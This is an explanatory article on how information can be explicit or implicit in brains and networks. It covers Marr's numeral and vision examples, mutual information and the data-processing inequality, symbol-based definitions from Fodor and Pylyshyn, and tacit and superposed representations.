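# Explicit and Implicit Information in Cognitive Science and Neuroscience

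## How can information be present without being explicit?

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists call information explicit when a brain, a computer or a neural network holds it in a form ready for use. They call it implicit when the system holds it in some other form or could derive it from what it holds. The distinction appears in research on vision, memory, language and skill, and more recently on the internal workings of artificial neural networks. Researchers disagree about what "ready for use" means. Different fields use different tests, and the same state can pass one test and fail another.

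Vision is the standard example. Light from a scene falls on about 100 million photoreceptors in the eye, and roughly one million ganglion cells send signals on to the brain through the optic nerve (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007, *Untangling invariant object recognition*). Except in awkward cases, such as an object almost hidden behind another, the activity of those ganglion cells is enough to determine which object is in view, since people recognise the object within a fraction of a second and nothing else about the scene reaches the brain through the eyes. But the brain must do a great deal of processing to identify the object from that activity. A face produces a new pattern each time it turns, comes closer or moves into shade, while two different objects can produce similar patterns (Rust, 2017, *Do rats see like we see?*). The pixels of a photograph present the same difficulty. In a lecture on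 MIT OpenCourseWare, DiCarlo remarks that a car's position, size and pose feel obvious to a viewer although they are only implicit in the pixels.

DiCarlo and Cox describe the difficulty geometrically. Each glimpse is a point in a space with a million axes, one for the response of each ganglion cell. All the images that one face could produce form a continuous curved surface in that space, and a second face forms another. The two surfaces do not cross, so each point belongs to at most one face, and the information needed to tell the faces apart is present. But the surfaces wind around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into a ball, so no flat cut can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox conclude that the trouble in everyday recognition is usually bad formatting, and only rarely missing or noisy information.

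### Vehicles, contents and consumers

A vehicle is the physical state that carries a message, and its content is the message. Egan (2013) stresses that the vehicle is the part with causal powers. The news that a shop has closed can be carried by ink on a card in the window or by sound waves from the shopkeeper's mouth. These are two vehicles with the same content. In the eye, the vehicle is a pattern of neural firing, and its content might be that a car is ahead.

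A representation is an internal state that researchers take to carry a content, though some use the word more loosely for any state that carries information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a person's heart rate, which in this looser sense represents how excited they are.

The consumer of information is whatever reads it, which may be a process, a neuron, a layer of a network, a person or an outside observer. The visual areas of the cortex are consumers of the signals from the retina, and so is a scientist with an electrode, but the two can differ greatly in what they are able to read. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, complain that much brain imaging research implicitly treats the experimenter as the receiver of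 the signal, when the main question is what information the rest of the brain can get from it.

Population activity is the list of firing rates in a group of neurons, or of activations in an artificial network, at one moment. Three neurons that fire at 12, 0 and 30 spikes per second give the list (12, 0, 30), which is a point in a space with three axes. A decoder is a function that a researcher fits to predict some variable from such lists. A very crude decoder might guess "car" whenever the third rate exceeds the first by more than ten, as it does here. A decoder can succeed whether or not anything in the brain performs the same calculation.

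### How much information is there?

So far "information" has had its everyday sense. Information theory gives it an exact one, which starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X, in bits, is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ [1/p(x)],

where the sum runs over the values that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

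I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate it with two linked coins. Each coin alone is fair, but they land the same way up 80% of the time. Before looking at either, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first coin. After seeing the second, the observer faces odds of 80 to 20, which correspond to about 0.72 bits. One coin therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the other.

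The problem arises because these formulas use only probabilities and have no term for computational effort. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computation could learn. Eyherabide and Samengo (2018), in *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code*, define the optimal decoder as the one that picks, for every response, the stimulus most probable given that response. To build it, a researcher must know the joint probability of every stimulus with every response, which takes a table of four entries for two coins but one too large to write down for a million ganglion cells.

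### What processing cannot add

Suppose that an input X produces a response R, and that R in turn produces a later response S, so that S depends on X only through R. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(X;S) ≤ I(X;R).

The proof is short. One can split the information that R and S jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;R) + I(X;S|R) = I(X;S) + I(X;R|S).

Here I(X;S|R) is the information S adds about X once R is known. This term is zero because S depends on X only through R. The last term, I(X;R|S), cannot be negative, so I(X;S) is at most I(X;R). The two are equal when S retains all the information R carried about X. Eyherabide and Samengo state both this result and a companion result for decoders, that the best decoder of S is never more accurate than the best decoder of R.

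An invertible recoding loses no information. If R can be computed back from S, the inequality also applies in the reverse direction, so the two quantities must be equal. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists this property next to the inequality, and *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves it for continuous variables, under any continuous recoding that never maps two values to the same value. For example, if the pixels of a photograph are rearranged according to a fixed list, anyone with the list can move them back. The scrambled picture therefore carries exactly as much information about the scene as the original, although a person looking at it sees only speckle.

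In an example small enough to check the arithmetic, a scene contains either a face or a house, with equal probability, and a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off whichever object is present. Two units respond to the scene, and each is either active (1) or silent (0).

| Scene | Code A: object unit, lamp unit | Code B: lamp unit, comparison unit |
|---|---|---|
| Face, lamp on | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
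| Face, lamp off | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| House, lamp on | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| House, lamp off | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both codes give each of the four scenes a different pattern, so each converts into the other without loss, and both carry the full 1 bit about the object. In code A, a consumer can get that bit from the first unit alone. In code B, neither unit alone carries any information about the object, because a face and a house remain equally likely whichever value the unit takes. The consumer has to compare the two units, which match for a face and differ for a house. Mutual information between scene and population is the same in both codes, so it cannot explain why code A is more convenient.

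The same reasoning applies to a brain or a deep network. Later stages cannot add information about the input, but they can change its format. In *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) make this point about the visual system, which they say reformats signals to make object identity more explicit. By this they mean that a simple weighted sum of the neurons' responses is enough to recover the object's identity.

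This argument holds only if R includes every route by which the input can reach S. If some fibres skip a stage, or if S also draws on a previous glimpse or another sense, S may well carry more information about the scene than the stage just before it. Past learning does not violate the inequality. What a person has learned about cars shapes the processing, but it is the same whichever picture arrives next, so it adds no information about which picture arrived.

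The inequality also limits the information in whole stages, not in single neurons, so the information per neuron can rise from one stage to the next. Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017, *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*) recorded 771 units, some single neurons and some small clusters, from four visual areas of anaesthetised rats. Their main analysis used ten objects in 23 views each. Between the first area and the last, the median information per neuron about which of the 230 pictures was on the screen fell by half, from about 0.12 to about 0.06 bits. Most of the lost information was about brightness. But for pairs of objects of nearly equal brightness, the information per neuron about which object was shown, whatever the view, increased. The share of that information that a very simple decoder could extract also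 increased, from about 55% to about 70%.

Object information per neuron can rise without violating the inequality. Changing from code B to code A raises the first unit's information about the object from 0 bits to 1 but leaves the pair's total unchanged. Similarly, the fall from 0.12 to 0.06 bits does not confirm the inequality, because neither figure measures a whole area. The recordings do show that the total can shrink while the part that matters for recognition becomes easier to access.

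### Present, usable, used

When people write that a brain area "represents" faces, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Researchers who say that a brain area encodes faces may mean that the information is present, so that activity in the area depends statistically on whether a face is in view. Any decoder that beats chance on new data shows this, however complex the decoder is. They may instead mean that the information is usable, so that some consumer could extract it with the means it has. Or they may mean that the system uses the information, so that the activity causally affects later processing or behaviour. Experimenters normally have to intervene to show this. For the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation produced face-like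 percepts and in which damage impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities.

The retina contains information about object identity, but not in a form that a simple decoder can read. So when a simple decoder fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that the decoder cannot handle. Information can also be readable without being used. When a person judges the overall drift of a cloud of moving dots, parts of the nervous system may carry the direction of individual dots in a readable form that has no influence on the judgement. Baker and colleagues also ask whether information is useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is useful to a rat that wants to climb out, but not to one that wants the cheese at the end, however its brain encodes the texture.

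Of the three, usability is the hardest to define because it depends on the consumer. An encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to apply it. By the same logic, Baker and colleagues observe, one could say that a person's retina does represent object identity for that person, whose brain contains the specialised decoder required, though not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. But if usability is taken that far, it no longer helps to distinguish explicit from implicit information, since any information a system eventually extracts would have been usable from the start. A definition of explicit information therefore has to limit what the consumer may do before it has the answer. The definitions differ mainly in where they set that limit, or in whether they consider the consumer at all.

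### Explicit content and explicit knowledge

Psychologists also call a person's knowledge "explicit". Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, argues that this is a different property from the explicitness of a content and has different criteria. Whether a person's knowledge is explicit may depend on conscious access, verbal report or voluntary control, while the explicitness of a content depends on how a system stores it. The visual system processes a great deal of information that nobody can ever become conscious of, but some of it could still be explicit within that system.

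In priming, people who have recently seen a word recognise it more readily when it flashes up again, even if they made no attempt to remember it. They carry information about the word that affects what they do. Steiner thinks the content is probably explicit in the system while the knowledge remains implicit. The behaviour alone does not establish this conjecture about storage, but the conjecture is coherent, so we cannot infer that a person's brain does not explicitly represent the information just because she cannot report it.

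### Five definitions

Five definitions of explicit information are in use. David Marr, who studied vision as a computational problem, held that a notation makes certain information explicit by making it easy for a process to read off, but pushes other information into the background. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, a content is explicit when the system contains a distinct physical symbol that encodes it. On a procedural definition, information is more explicit the less computation a given consumer needs to obtain it. Many psychologists call knowledge explicit when the person who has it can bring it to mind and report it. Neuroscientists who record from many cells at once commonly call a variable explicit when a linear decoder can recover it from a weighted sum of the cells' activities.

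## What does Marr mean by making information explicit?

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) treats seeing as constructing a series of descriptions of the scene. He defines a representation in the opening chapter as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", together with rules for applying the system.

Marr uses "formal system" to mean a set of symbols with rules for putting them together, such as musical notation or the alphabet. Applying the system to a particular thing produces a description, so a score is a description of a symphony in musical notation. Marr's "representation" is therefore the whole scheme. Most other writers use the word for a particular internal state that carries content, which is closer to what he calls a description.

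Marr's definition of a representation excludes, for example, the property lists that programmers in artificial intelligence often used to store knowledge. These lists pair attributes with values, such as "colour: grey" and "weight: large". They do not qualify because a property list does not determine what it can describe or whether each thing has only one description in it. The list is a mechanism, and the programmer who uses it still has to decide what to make explicit.

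An ordinary image makes explicit the light intensity at each point. For Marr, information is thus explicit only in some notation, and the same fact about a scene may be explicit in one description and implicit in another.

### Thirty-seven in three notations

Marr's standard example is the writing of numbers. Thirty-seven is written as 37 in Arabic numerals (3 × 10 + 7 × 1), 100101 in binary (32 + 4 + 1), and XXXVII in Roman numerals (three tens, a five and two ones). The Arabic numeral makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of 10, and the binary numeral makes explicit how it breaks down into powers of 2. All three carry the same information, because anyone who knows the rules can convert each into the others.

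| Number | Arabic | Binary | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-seven | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
| One thousand | 1000 | 1111101000 | M |
| One thousand and twenty-four | 1024 | 10000000000 | MXXIV |

In Arabic numerals, a power of 10 is written as a 1 followed only by zeros (or by nothing), so a reader can see at a glance that 1000 is a power of 10. If the same number is written in binary, the reader has to convert it or repeatedly divide it by ten. Binary makes powers of 2 equally easy to recognize, so a reader can immediately see that 1024 is one, but with the Arabic numeral they may have to halve it ten times to reach 1. Thirty-seven is too easy a case to show the difference, because an odd number greater than 1 can't be a power of 10 or of 2.

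Multiplication is harder in Roman numerals than in the other two notations. To multiply 37 by 12 in Arabic numerals, one adds 74 and 370 to get 444. To multiply XXXVII by XII, one can multiply every symbol in the first by every symbol in the second, which takes eighteen small products. These add up to three Cs, an L, eight Xs, two Vs and four Is, which one must then regroup to get CDXLIV. Marr thought this extra work was a key reason why Roman culture did not develop mathematics as Arabic cultures did, though his history is doubtful because he places the Arabic cultures before the Roman one.

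Marr concludes that any notation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be quite hard to recover. Computer engineers faced this trade-off when choosing a number base. People supply numbers in base 10 and want answers in base 10, but electronic circuits are more efficient in base 2. General-purpose computers of Marr's day converted numbers to binary and back, while most pocket calculators worked in decimal throughout, which made their circuits less efficient.

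### One photograph, described three times

Suppose a photograph shows a person holding out one arm in front of a wall. At first the only description is an array of intensities, in which the arm is several thousand numbers not marked off from the rest. In Marr's theory, the visual system then builds three more descriptions, each from the one before.

The first is the primal sketch, which makes explicit where the intensity changes and how those changes are arranged. To find them, Marr applies a filter to the image:

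(∇²G) * I

Here I is the image, G is a bell-shaped function that blurs it, ∇² adds up the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, and * means the filter acts at every point. Where brightness jumps, its first derivative peaks and its second derivative passes through zero, so the edges lie at the zero-crossings of the filtered image. Filters of several sizes pick up fine and coarse changes. If zero-crossings appear at the same position and orientation in filters of neighbouring sizes, Marr attributes them to one physical cause, such as a crease, a shadow or the boundary of an object.

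The result is a list of edges, bars, blobs and line endings, each with its measurements. One entry in Marr's worked example is a blob at position (146, 21), with orientation 105, contrast 76, length 16 and width 6. The edge of the sleeve in the photograph now has its own entries, and a later process can look up their orientation without going back to the pixels.

The intensity at each point is no longer explicit, but Marr hoped it was not lost altogether. A theorem by B. F. Logan shows that certain one-dimensional signals can be rebuilt from their zero-crossings alone, up to an overall constant. Keith Nishihara, Marr's colleague at MIT, found encouraging evidence that filtered images can be rebuilt from their zero-crossings and slopes. But Marr conceded that Logan's theorem was not strong enough to settle the question for vision.

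A portrait of Abraham Lincoln made of large uniform squares shows how information can be present at one step and missing from the next. The larger filters produce zero-crossings that roughly trace Lincoln's face, but viewers cannot see the face, even with effort, unless they squint or defocus the picture. According to Marr, the zero-crossings from the smaller filters, which follow the edges of the squares, already account for those from the larger ones, so the sketch does not include the face.

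### Giving things a name

Marr's *Early Processing of Visual Information* (1976) sets out four principles for designing complex symbolic systems. Under one of them, the principle of explicit naming, a system should give a collection of data a name before any process treats it as a whole. Once the collection has a name, the system can attach properties to it as a single item, and other processes can refer to it. Marr cites this principle in *Representing Visual Information* (1977) when he says that the important point about a representation is that it makes certain information explicit.

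In the primal sketch, the names are "place tokens", which mark significant places in the image. A token can stand for a blob, a small cluster of dots or the end of a bar. When items as different as these lie in a row, people see the alignment at once. Marr takes this as evidence that each item produces a token and that the process that detects alignment works on the tokens, largely regardless of what produced them. The sketch also contains "virtual lines" between nearby tokens. These lines make explicit that two places are related, as well as the distance and direction between them.

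Kent Stevens, another of Marr's colleagues, tested the idea with pairs of random-dot patterns. One pattern is a slightly rotated or expanded copy of the other, and people see a swirl or a burst when the two are laid on top of each other. Stevens wrote an algorithm that gives each dot a token, draws virtual lines to its neighbours and picks the most common orientation in each neighbourhood. It matched human performance best when it sorted orientations into bins about 10 degrees wide. People also still see the pattern when one copy consists of squares and the other of clusters of four dots, which is hard to explain if the visual system only compares brightness. These results show that tokens and virtual lines are enough to explain the effect, though they don't prove that the brain contains tokens.

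Making a few relations explicit can also leave much other information implicit. The primal sketch does not record the angle between two lines, but the angle follows from their orientations. Virtual lines between neighbouring tokens often determine the geometry of a whole figure, even when the lengths of those lines are only roughly known. Marr compares this to the work of the archaeologist Flinders Petrie, who judged how many characteristics pottery from different graves along the Nile shared. Statistical methods can recover the burial dates quite accurately from those similarities, although no single comparison includes a date.

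### Surfaces and sticks

The second description of the photograph is the 2½-D sketch. It makes explicit which way each visible patch of surface faces, roughly how far away it is, and where depth or orientation changes abruptly. Stereo vision, motion, shading and texture contribute to it. Marr pictures the orientations as needles covering the image. A needle's length shows how steeply the surface slants away from the viewer, and its direction shows which way the surface slants. The needles change gradually across the rounded sleeve, and the sketch marks a jump in depth between the sleeve's edge and the wall behind it.

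But the sketch still has no entry for the arm. Marr compares the sketch to a covering of fish scales, each specifying only the orientation of its own small patch. The arm is implicit in the arrangement of many scales, and finding it would take a rather sophisticated analysis. The sketch also depends on the viewpoint, so most of its entries change if the person turns round.

The third description, the 3-D model, uses coordinates fixed to the object. It describes a person as a stick figure, with one axis for the whole body and shorter axes for the trunk, head and limbs. Each part can have its own model, so the arm divides into an upper arm and a forearm, and the hand into a palm and fingers. A single stick stands for the arm, and its place relative to the trunk stays the same when the whole person turns. The orientation of each patch of sleeve becomes harder to recover or is lost. Details much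 smaller than the sticks are absent, so a figure made only of arm-sized sticks has no fingers. Marr therefore distinguishes between information that a scheme makes explicit, information that it makes available only indirectly, and information that it discards.

Parts of Marr's theory of these visual stages have not held up well. Marr himself wrote that little was known about the 2½-D sketch, including whether it existed in the form he proposed. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Shimon Ullman reports that later experiments and models challenged the central role of 3-D models in recognition, and that computer vision had turned almost entirely to matching appearances. He thinks people probably use both methods. Marr's definition of explicitness does not depend on whether his theory of vision is right, because a catalogue of appearances also makes some information explicit and leaves other information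 in the background.

### Judging a scheme for shape

A scheme can make a lot of information explicit and still not help with recognition. Marr and Nishihara (1978), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three-Dimensional Shapes*, proposed three criteria for schemes that describe shape. The first is accessibility, which means that a system can compute the description from an image using a reasonable amount of time and memory. The second combines scope, the class of shapes the scheme can describe, with uniqueness, which requires each of those shapes to have one standard description. The third combines stability, which requires similar shapes to have similar descriptions, with sensitivity, which requires the scheme to be able to express subtle differences.

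These demands conflict. A scheme that builds every shape out of tiny cubes has a very wide scope, but if the cubes shift by half their width, the description of the same shape can change considerably. Cubes a foot across largely avoid that problem, but they lose detail: a person would be a stack of about six cubes, with no arms or legs. Marr and Nishihara use sticks of several sizes, because the long ones give a stable description and the short ones capture detail. Sticks have a narrower scope than cubes, however, because some shapes, such as a crumpled newspaper, have no obvious axes.

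Accessibility in this sense is how hard a description is to produce, as distinct from how hard it is to use. Marr notes that descriptions centred on the viewer are easier to produce but harder to use for recognition. Uniqueness affects how hard a description is to use. If one shape could have many descriptions, a process that had found the right one might still have to work out whether it matched the one in memory.

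### Does the visual system know that objects are rigid?

Marr's theory relies partly on things that appear in none of the descriptions. Ullman made a film of dots on two invisible cylinders turning in opposite directions. Each frame looks like a random scatter, but when the film runs, people see the cylinders. In principle, infinitely many other movements of the dots could produce the same film, including a randomly changing snowstorm.

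Assuming that the dots belong to rigid bodies removes the ambiguity. Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, fix the points' three-dimensional arrangement if they form a rigid body. The proof assumes that there is no perspective and that the points have already been matched across the views, and it leaves open which of two mirror-image arrangements is correct. Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. With one point as the origin, the positions of the other three take nine numbers, and the two rotations between views take three each, for a total of fifteen. Each view supplies two coordinates for each of the three points, which gives six equations. Two views give twelve equations, which is too few, and three give eighteen. The extra equations allow a check on rigidity, because points that do not move rigidly will almost never satisfy them all.

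The assumption that objects are rigid is built into the procedure, which searches only for rigid solutions. No symbol in the primal sketch or the 2½-D sketch represents it. Marr calls such assumptions general knowledge embedded in the early visual processes. He contrasts them with the specific hypotheses used by some computer vision programs of the 1970s, such as the hypothesis that a black blob at desk level is probably a telephone. A program that uses such hypotheses needs a great many of them and has to find the right one at the right moment.

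"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for the rigidity assumption, as Marr's example of a cash register suggests. The total on a register does not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods, because addition is commutative, and Marr uses this fact to explain why adding is the right operation. But no part of the register represents commutativity, and few people would say that the register knows about it. Commutativity is part of the theorist's explanation of why the register works, just as rigidity is part of the explanation of how people see shape from motion.

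Egan, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Vision*, considers a lump of jelly wobbling through space. She thinks a module that assumes rigidity would probably get the jelly's shape wrong, though modules that use shading or stereo vision could correct the error. Marr expected the strict procedure to find no solution in such a case, but he also wanted an algorithm that could handle objects that are not quite rigid. On either view, telling the viewer that the object is jelly would not change what the module does, because a module in Egan's sense cannot use the person's beliefs. Unlike ordinary knowledge, the rigidity assumption cannot be recalled, doubted or combined with other knowledge. It is reasonable to say that the visual system "knows" objects are rigid if this means only that it is adapted to a world where most of them are, which does not imply that the brain stores a statement saying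 so.

Egan raises a similar question about Bayesian models of vision, which combine the evidence in an image with prior probabilities, such as the high probability that light comes from above. She finds innate knowledge of very general constraints like this plausible, but asks whether the visual system can really know the probability calculus. By Marr's definition, whether a model represents a given prior depends on how the model uses it. The model represents the prior if a process looks it up as a stored number. If the prior exists only in the fixed strengths of connections between neurons, the model does not represent it, as with rigidity, unless some other process can read those strengths.

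### Symbols or ease?

Marr treats two claims about Arabic numerals as one. The first is that the numeral 37 makes explicit the number's breakdown into powers of 10, which is what its digits stand for. The second is about an operation, because it says that Arabic numerals make it easy to discover whether a number is a power of 10. Both claims hold in his examples, but one can hold without the other.

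Information can be easy to obtain even when no symbol stands for it. No digit in 1024 means "even", but a reader can tell from the last digit that the number is even. Information can also be explicit but hard to obtain. Suppose that people wrote the same digits in any order, each labeled with its power of 10, so that 1024 might appear as "2 tens, 4 ones, 1 thousand, 0 hundreds". Each digit would stand for what it does now, and the breakdown into powers of 10 would be just as explicit. But to find the larger of two long numbers, a reader would first have to search each one for its highest power.

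Marr's account of vision also shifts between the two ideas. When he discusses the 2½-D sketch, "explicit" means that a quantity has its own symbol. He asks whether the sketch contains both depth and surface orientation, or only depth, with orientation "computed on demand by local differentiation". Orientation at a point follows from how depth changes around it, so computing it means comparing the depths of neighbouring points, which is one of the easiest visual computations. If ease were enough for explicitness, a map of depth would already make orientation explicit, and Marr would have little reason to look for evidence on the question. The evidence he finds is that people judge orientation to within a degree or two, but compare the distances of widely separated surfaces poorly. He tentatively concludes that the visual system represents orientation accurately and depth only roughly.

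In other passages, Marr's argument depends on how much processing an operation takes. He calls the arm implicit in the 2½-D sketch because so much analysis is needed to find it. He also recommends measuring surface orientation from the direction straight ahead instead of from the line of sight to each surface. Two parallel surfaces then have the same angle, so a process can easily tell that they are parallel, although neither coordinate system has a symbol for "parallel".

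Ease also depends on what the consumer can already do. A programmer who has memorised the powers of 2 recognises 1024 immediately in Arabic numerals, and a machine with a fast circuit for converting between bases could easily answer both of Marr's questions in either notation. Which notation makes numbers easier to handle also depends on the operation. In a notation that lists prime factors, 444 is written 2 · 2 · 3 · 37. Multiplying two numbers then only requires joining their lists, which is simpler than any method taught in school, but adding them is much harder.

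Marr says the 3-D model is for recognition, and his criteria of uniqueness and stability describe what recognition needs. But he never lists the basic steps a consumer may take, or says how many it may take before the information no longer counts as explicit. If there were no limit, the pixels of the photograph would make the arm explicit, since the visual system eventually finds it there. If the limit were zero, only what the symbols themselves stand for would be explicit, and his remarks about ease would be irrelevant.

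Later writers filled the gap in different ways. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh kept the idea of ease and proposed measuring it by the computation needed to reach the information. Neuroscientists who describe the visual pathway as untangling object identity allow only one operation for reaching the information, a weighted sum. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, whether information is explicit depends instead on whether there is a symbol for it.

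## Must explicit information be carried by a distinct symbol?

Fodor and Pylyshyn think explicit information must be carried by a distinct symbol. Steiner finds much the same definition in both: a content is explicit when the system contains a distinct physical token that encodes it through its syntax. A token's syntax consists of the features that determine how the system processes it, regardless of what the token means. Fodor compares syntax to the shape of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. This definition is structural and does not depend on how much effort it takes to use the information.

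Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the rule works however complicated the parts are. The second machine is a connectionist network, a set of simple units that excite or inhibit each other through connections of various strengths. Its designer labels one node "A and B" and another "A", and activity in the first node excites the second. No part of the "A and B" node means A. The labels are only for human readers, so swapping them would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the tape machine does.

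Structure can carry information that a list of parts leaves out. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally by activating six units: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would activate the same six. Adding a unit for every combination, such as "John as the lover of Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs but would require roughly as many units as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about as many twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

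Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that mental symbols literally correspond to physical structures in the brain, and that these structures cause behaviour. But a symbol's physical token need not be compact. In an ordinary computer, two symbols that are neighbours in an expression can be spread over many separate places in the memory.

### Fodor's slogan and the tortoise

Fodor's slogan is "No intentional causation without explicit representation". Intentional causation occurs when a thought has an effect because of what the thought is about. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but only the second desire makes her go to her office. On Fodor's view, that desire must have an explicit token in her head at the time.

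The slogan covers only what Fodor calls core cases. Most people would say that Alice believes giraffes cannot ride bicycles, even if she has never considered it. Fodor allows such dispositional beliefs but, as Chandler (2000) explains in *On Being Inexplicit*, thinks they cannot explain anything she does. He compares them to impure water, which people call water although only the H₂O in it quenches thirst.

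The slogan also does not require the rules of thought to be explicit. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that some rules cannot be, borrowing the argument from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts P and accepts "if P then Q", but will not conclude Q. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if both of those are true then Q is true. The tortoise still does not conclude Q, and he can go on accepting premises like this for ever. The same regress arises in a computer. If the tape machine stored its rule as a sentence, something would have to read the sentence and carry it out. If another stored sentence governed the reading, something would have to carry out that one too. At some point the machine must go from one state to the next because of how it is wired.

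Engineers can even wire in the whole program, provided the machine never needs to examine or change it. The symbols the program transforms must still be explicit. For instance, a program that analyses English sentences must build explicit descriptions of their structure, but it does not need a stored grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore reject a common objection to their theory, that people follow rules they do not represent anywhere.

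### Eeyore's ears and the pocket calculator

The philosopher Daniel Dennett divided representation into explicit, implicit and tacit. Spitzer (2016) explains this division in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* with examples such as the word "cat", which explicitly represents a cat. For Dennett, a system has explicit information only if it contains a physically structured object that has a meaning and is located where it can affect what the system does, and the system has a mechanism for reading that object. A note taped inside a computer's case is therefore not explicit information for the computer.

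Dennett uses "implicit" more narrowly than usual, for information that follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. But logical implication, like mutual information, doesn't depend on how much work is needed to reach the answer. Anyone who stored Euclid's axioms would implicitly represent every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has thought of. Chandler doubts that such information can explain behaviour unless the system derives it, and at that point it becomes explicit.

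A pocket calculator tacitly represents the rules of arithmetic. Engineers designed its circuits to produce correct answers without storing sentences such as "2 + 2 = 4" or deriving the answers from stored axioms. If the calculator instead looked up each sum in a stored table, the table's entries would be explicit. Marr's rigidity assumption is tacit in the same way as the calculator's rules. Dennett conceded that he had defined "tacit" only loosely, by pointing to examples.

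### A queen that comes out too early

Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early," although nothing in the program explicitly represented this. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a system can contain such information when none of its symbols carries it.

A program can hold information through the order in which it carries out its instructions. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits always verifies that the power supply works before it checks the capacitors. If it has reached the instruction "check the capacitors", the power supply must be working. The program has this information although no symbol in its memory means "the power supply is OK". The computer does keep track of which instruction comes next, but that record represents only a place in the program. The information also depends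 on the rest of the program, because if a programmer added a shortcut straight to the capacitor check, reaching that instruction would no longer imply that the power supply works.

A chess program could bring out its queen early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. It also scores moves by how aggressive they are, which suits the middle of a game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the other pieces' moves and soon reaches the queen.

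Information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins imagines giving someone directions to his house that use only left and right turns and landmarks. The directions determine where he lives without stating it. A person with one set of directions to his house and another to Paul's would have to follow both sets, or trace them on a map, to tell whether the two men live together. In the chess case, good opponents might regularly create positions in which only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins remarks that bringing out the queen would then be the opponent's goal.

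Finally, even if a program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", Cummins denies that the program believes it should do so. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason with those representations, but it merely executes the instruction. The instruction may exist as text on a disk, but the chess program does not read it. Another program, the interpreter, reads it and carries it out. So the same token can be explicit for one system and not for another running on the same machine.

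Cummins says that a chess program represents its instructions only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, stretch". But Spitzer thinks that tacit representations are genuine representations. She uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's standard that a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. She argues that a calculator's circuits meet this standard for arithmetic, and that the body of a female cricket meets it too, because her hearing is tuned to the song of males of her species and steers her towards them without any map or plan.

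Requiring a function excludes some absurd cases. Planets obey Kepler's laws, but Chandler notes that their motion serves no function, so they do not tacitly believe the laws. The requirement less clearly excludes rubber bands. Manufacturers make them to stretch, and if a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, a band's structure seems to carry information about how to stretch. But this dispute is about the word "representation", and neither side thinks the rules are explicit.

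### Two ages in two connections

Connectionist networks raise a harder problem, because they can store facts as well as rules without giving each its own symbol. Steiner distinguishes local, distributed and superposed storage. A very small network can illustrate all three.

Suppose a network has two input units and one output unit, and its task is to give the ages of a household's pets. The cat is 15 and the dog is 11. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection.

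| | Input for cat | Input for dog | Connection strengths | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit for each pet | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 15, 11 | 15 and 11 |
| A pattern for each pet | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 13, 2 | 15 and 11 |

In the first version, storage is local. Each pet has its own unit and each age has its own connection, so when the dog turns 12, only the dog's connection has to change.

In the second version the inputs are distributed, because each pet is a pattern over both units. The ages are superposed, because both connections help to store both ages. When the dog turns 12, the connection strengths must become 13.5 and 1.5, because if only one of them changed, the network would give the wrong age for the cat.

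The cat's input pattern shows that distributed information can be explicit. No single unit stands for the cat, but the pattern (1, 1) does, and it appears whenever the question is about the cat. A distributed pattern can therefore be a symbol in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, provided the system processes it as one. *Neural Representations Observed*, a paper in *Minds and Machines*, makes a similar point about the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. Neuroscientists often cite the motor cortex as a classic case of explicit coding, yet they need the firing rates of a whole population of neurons to find the velocity of an animal's arm.

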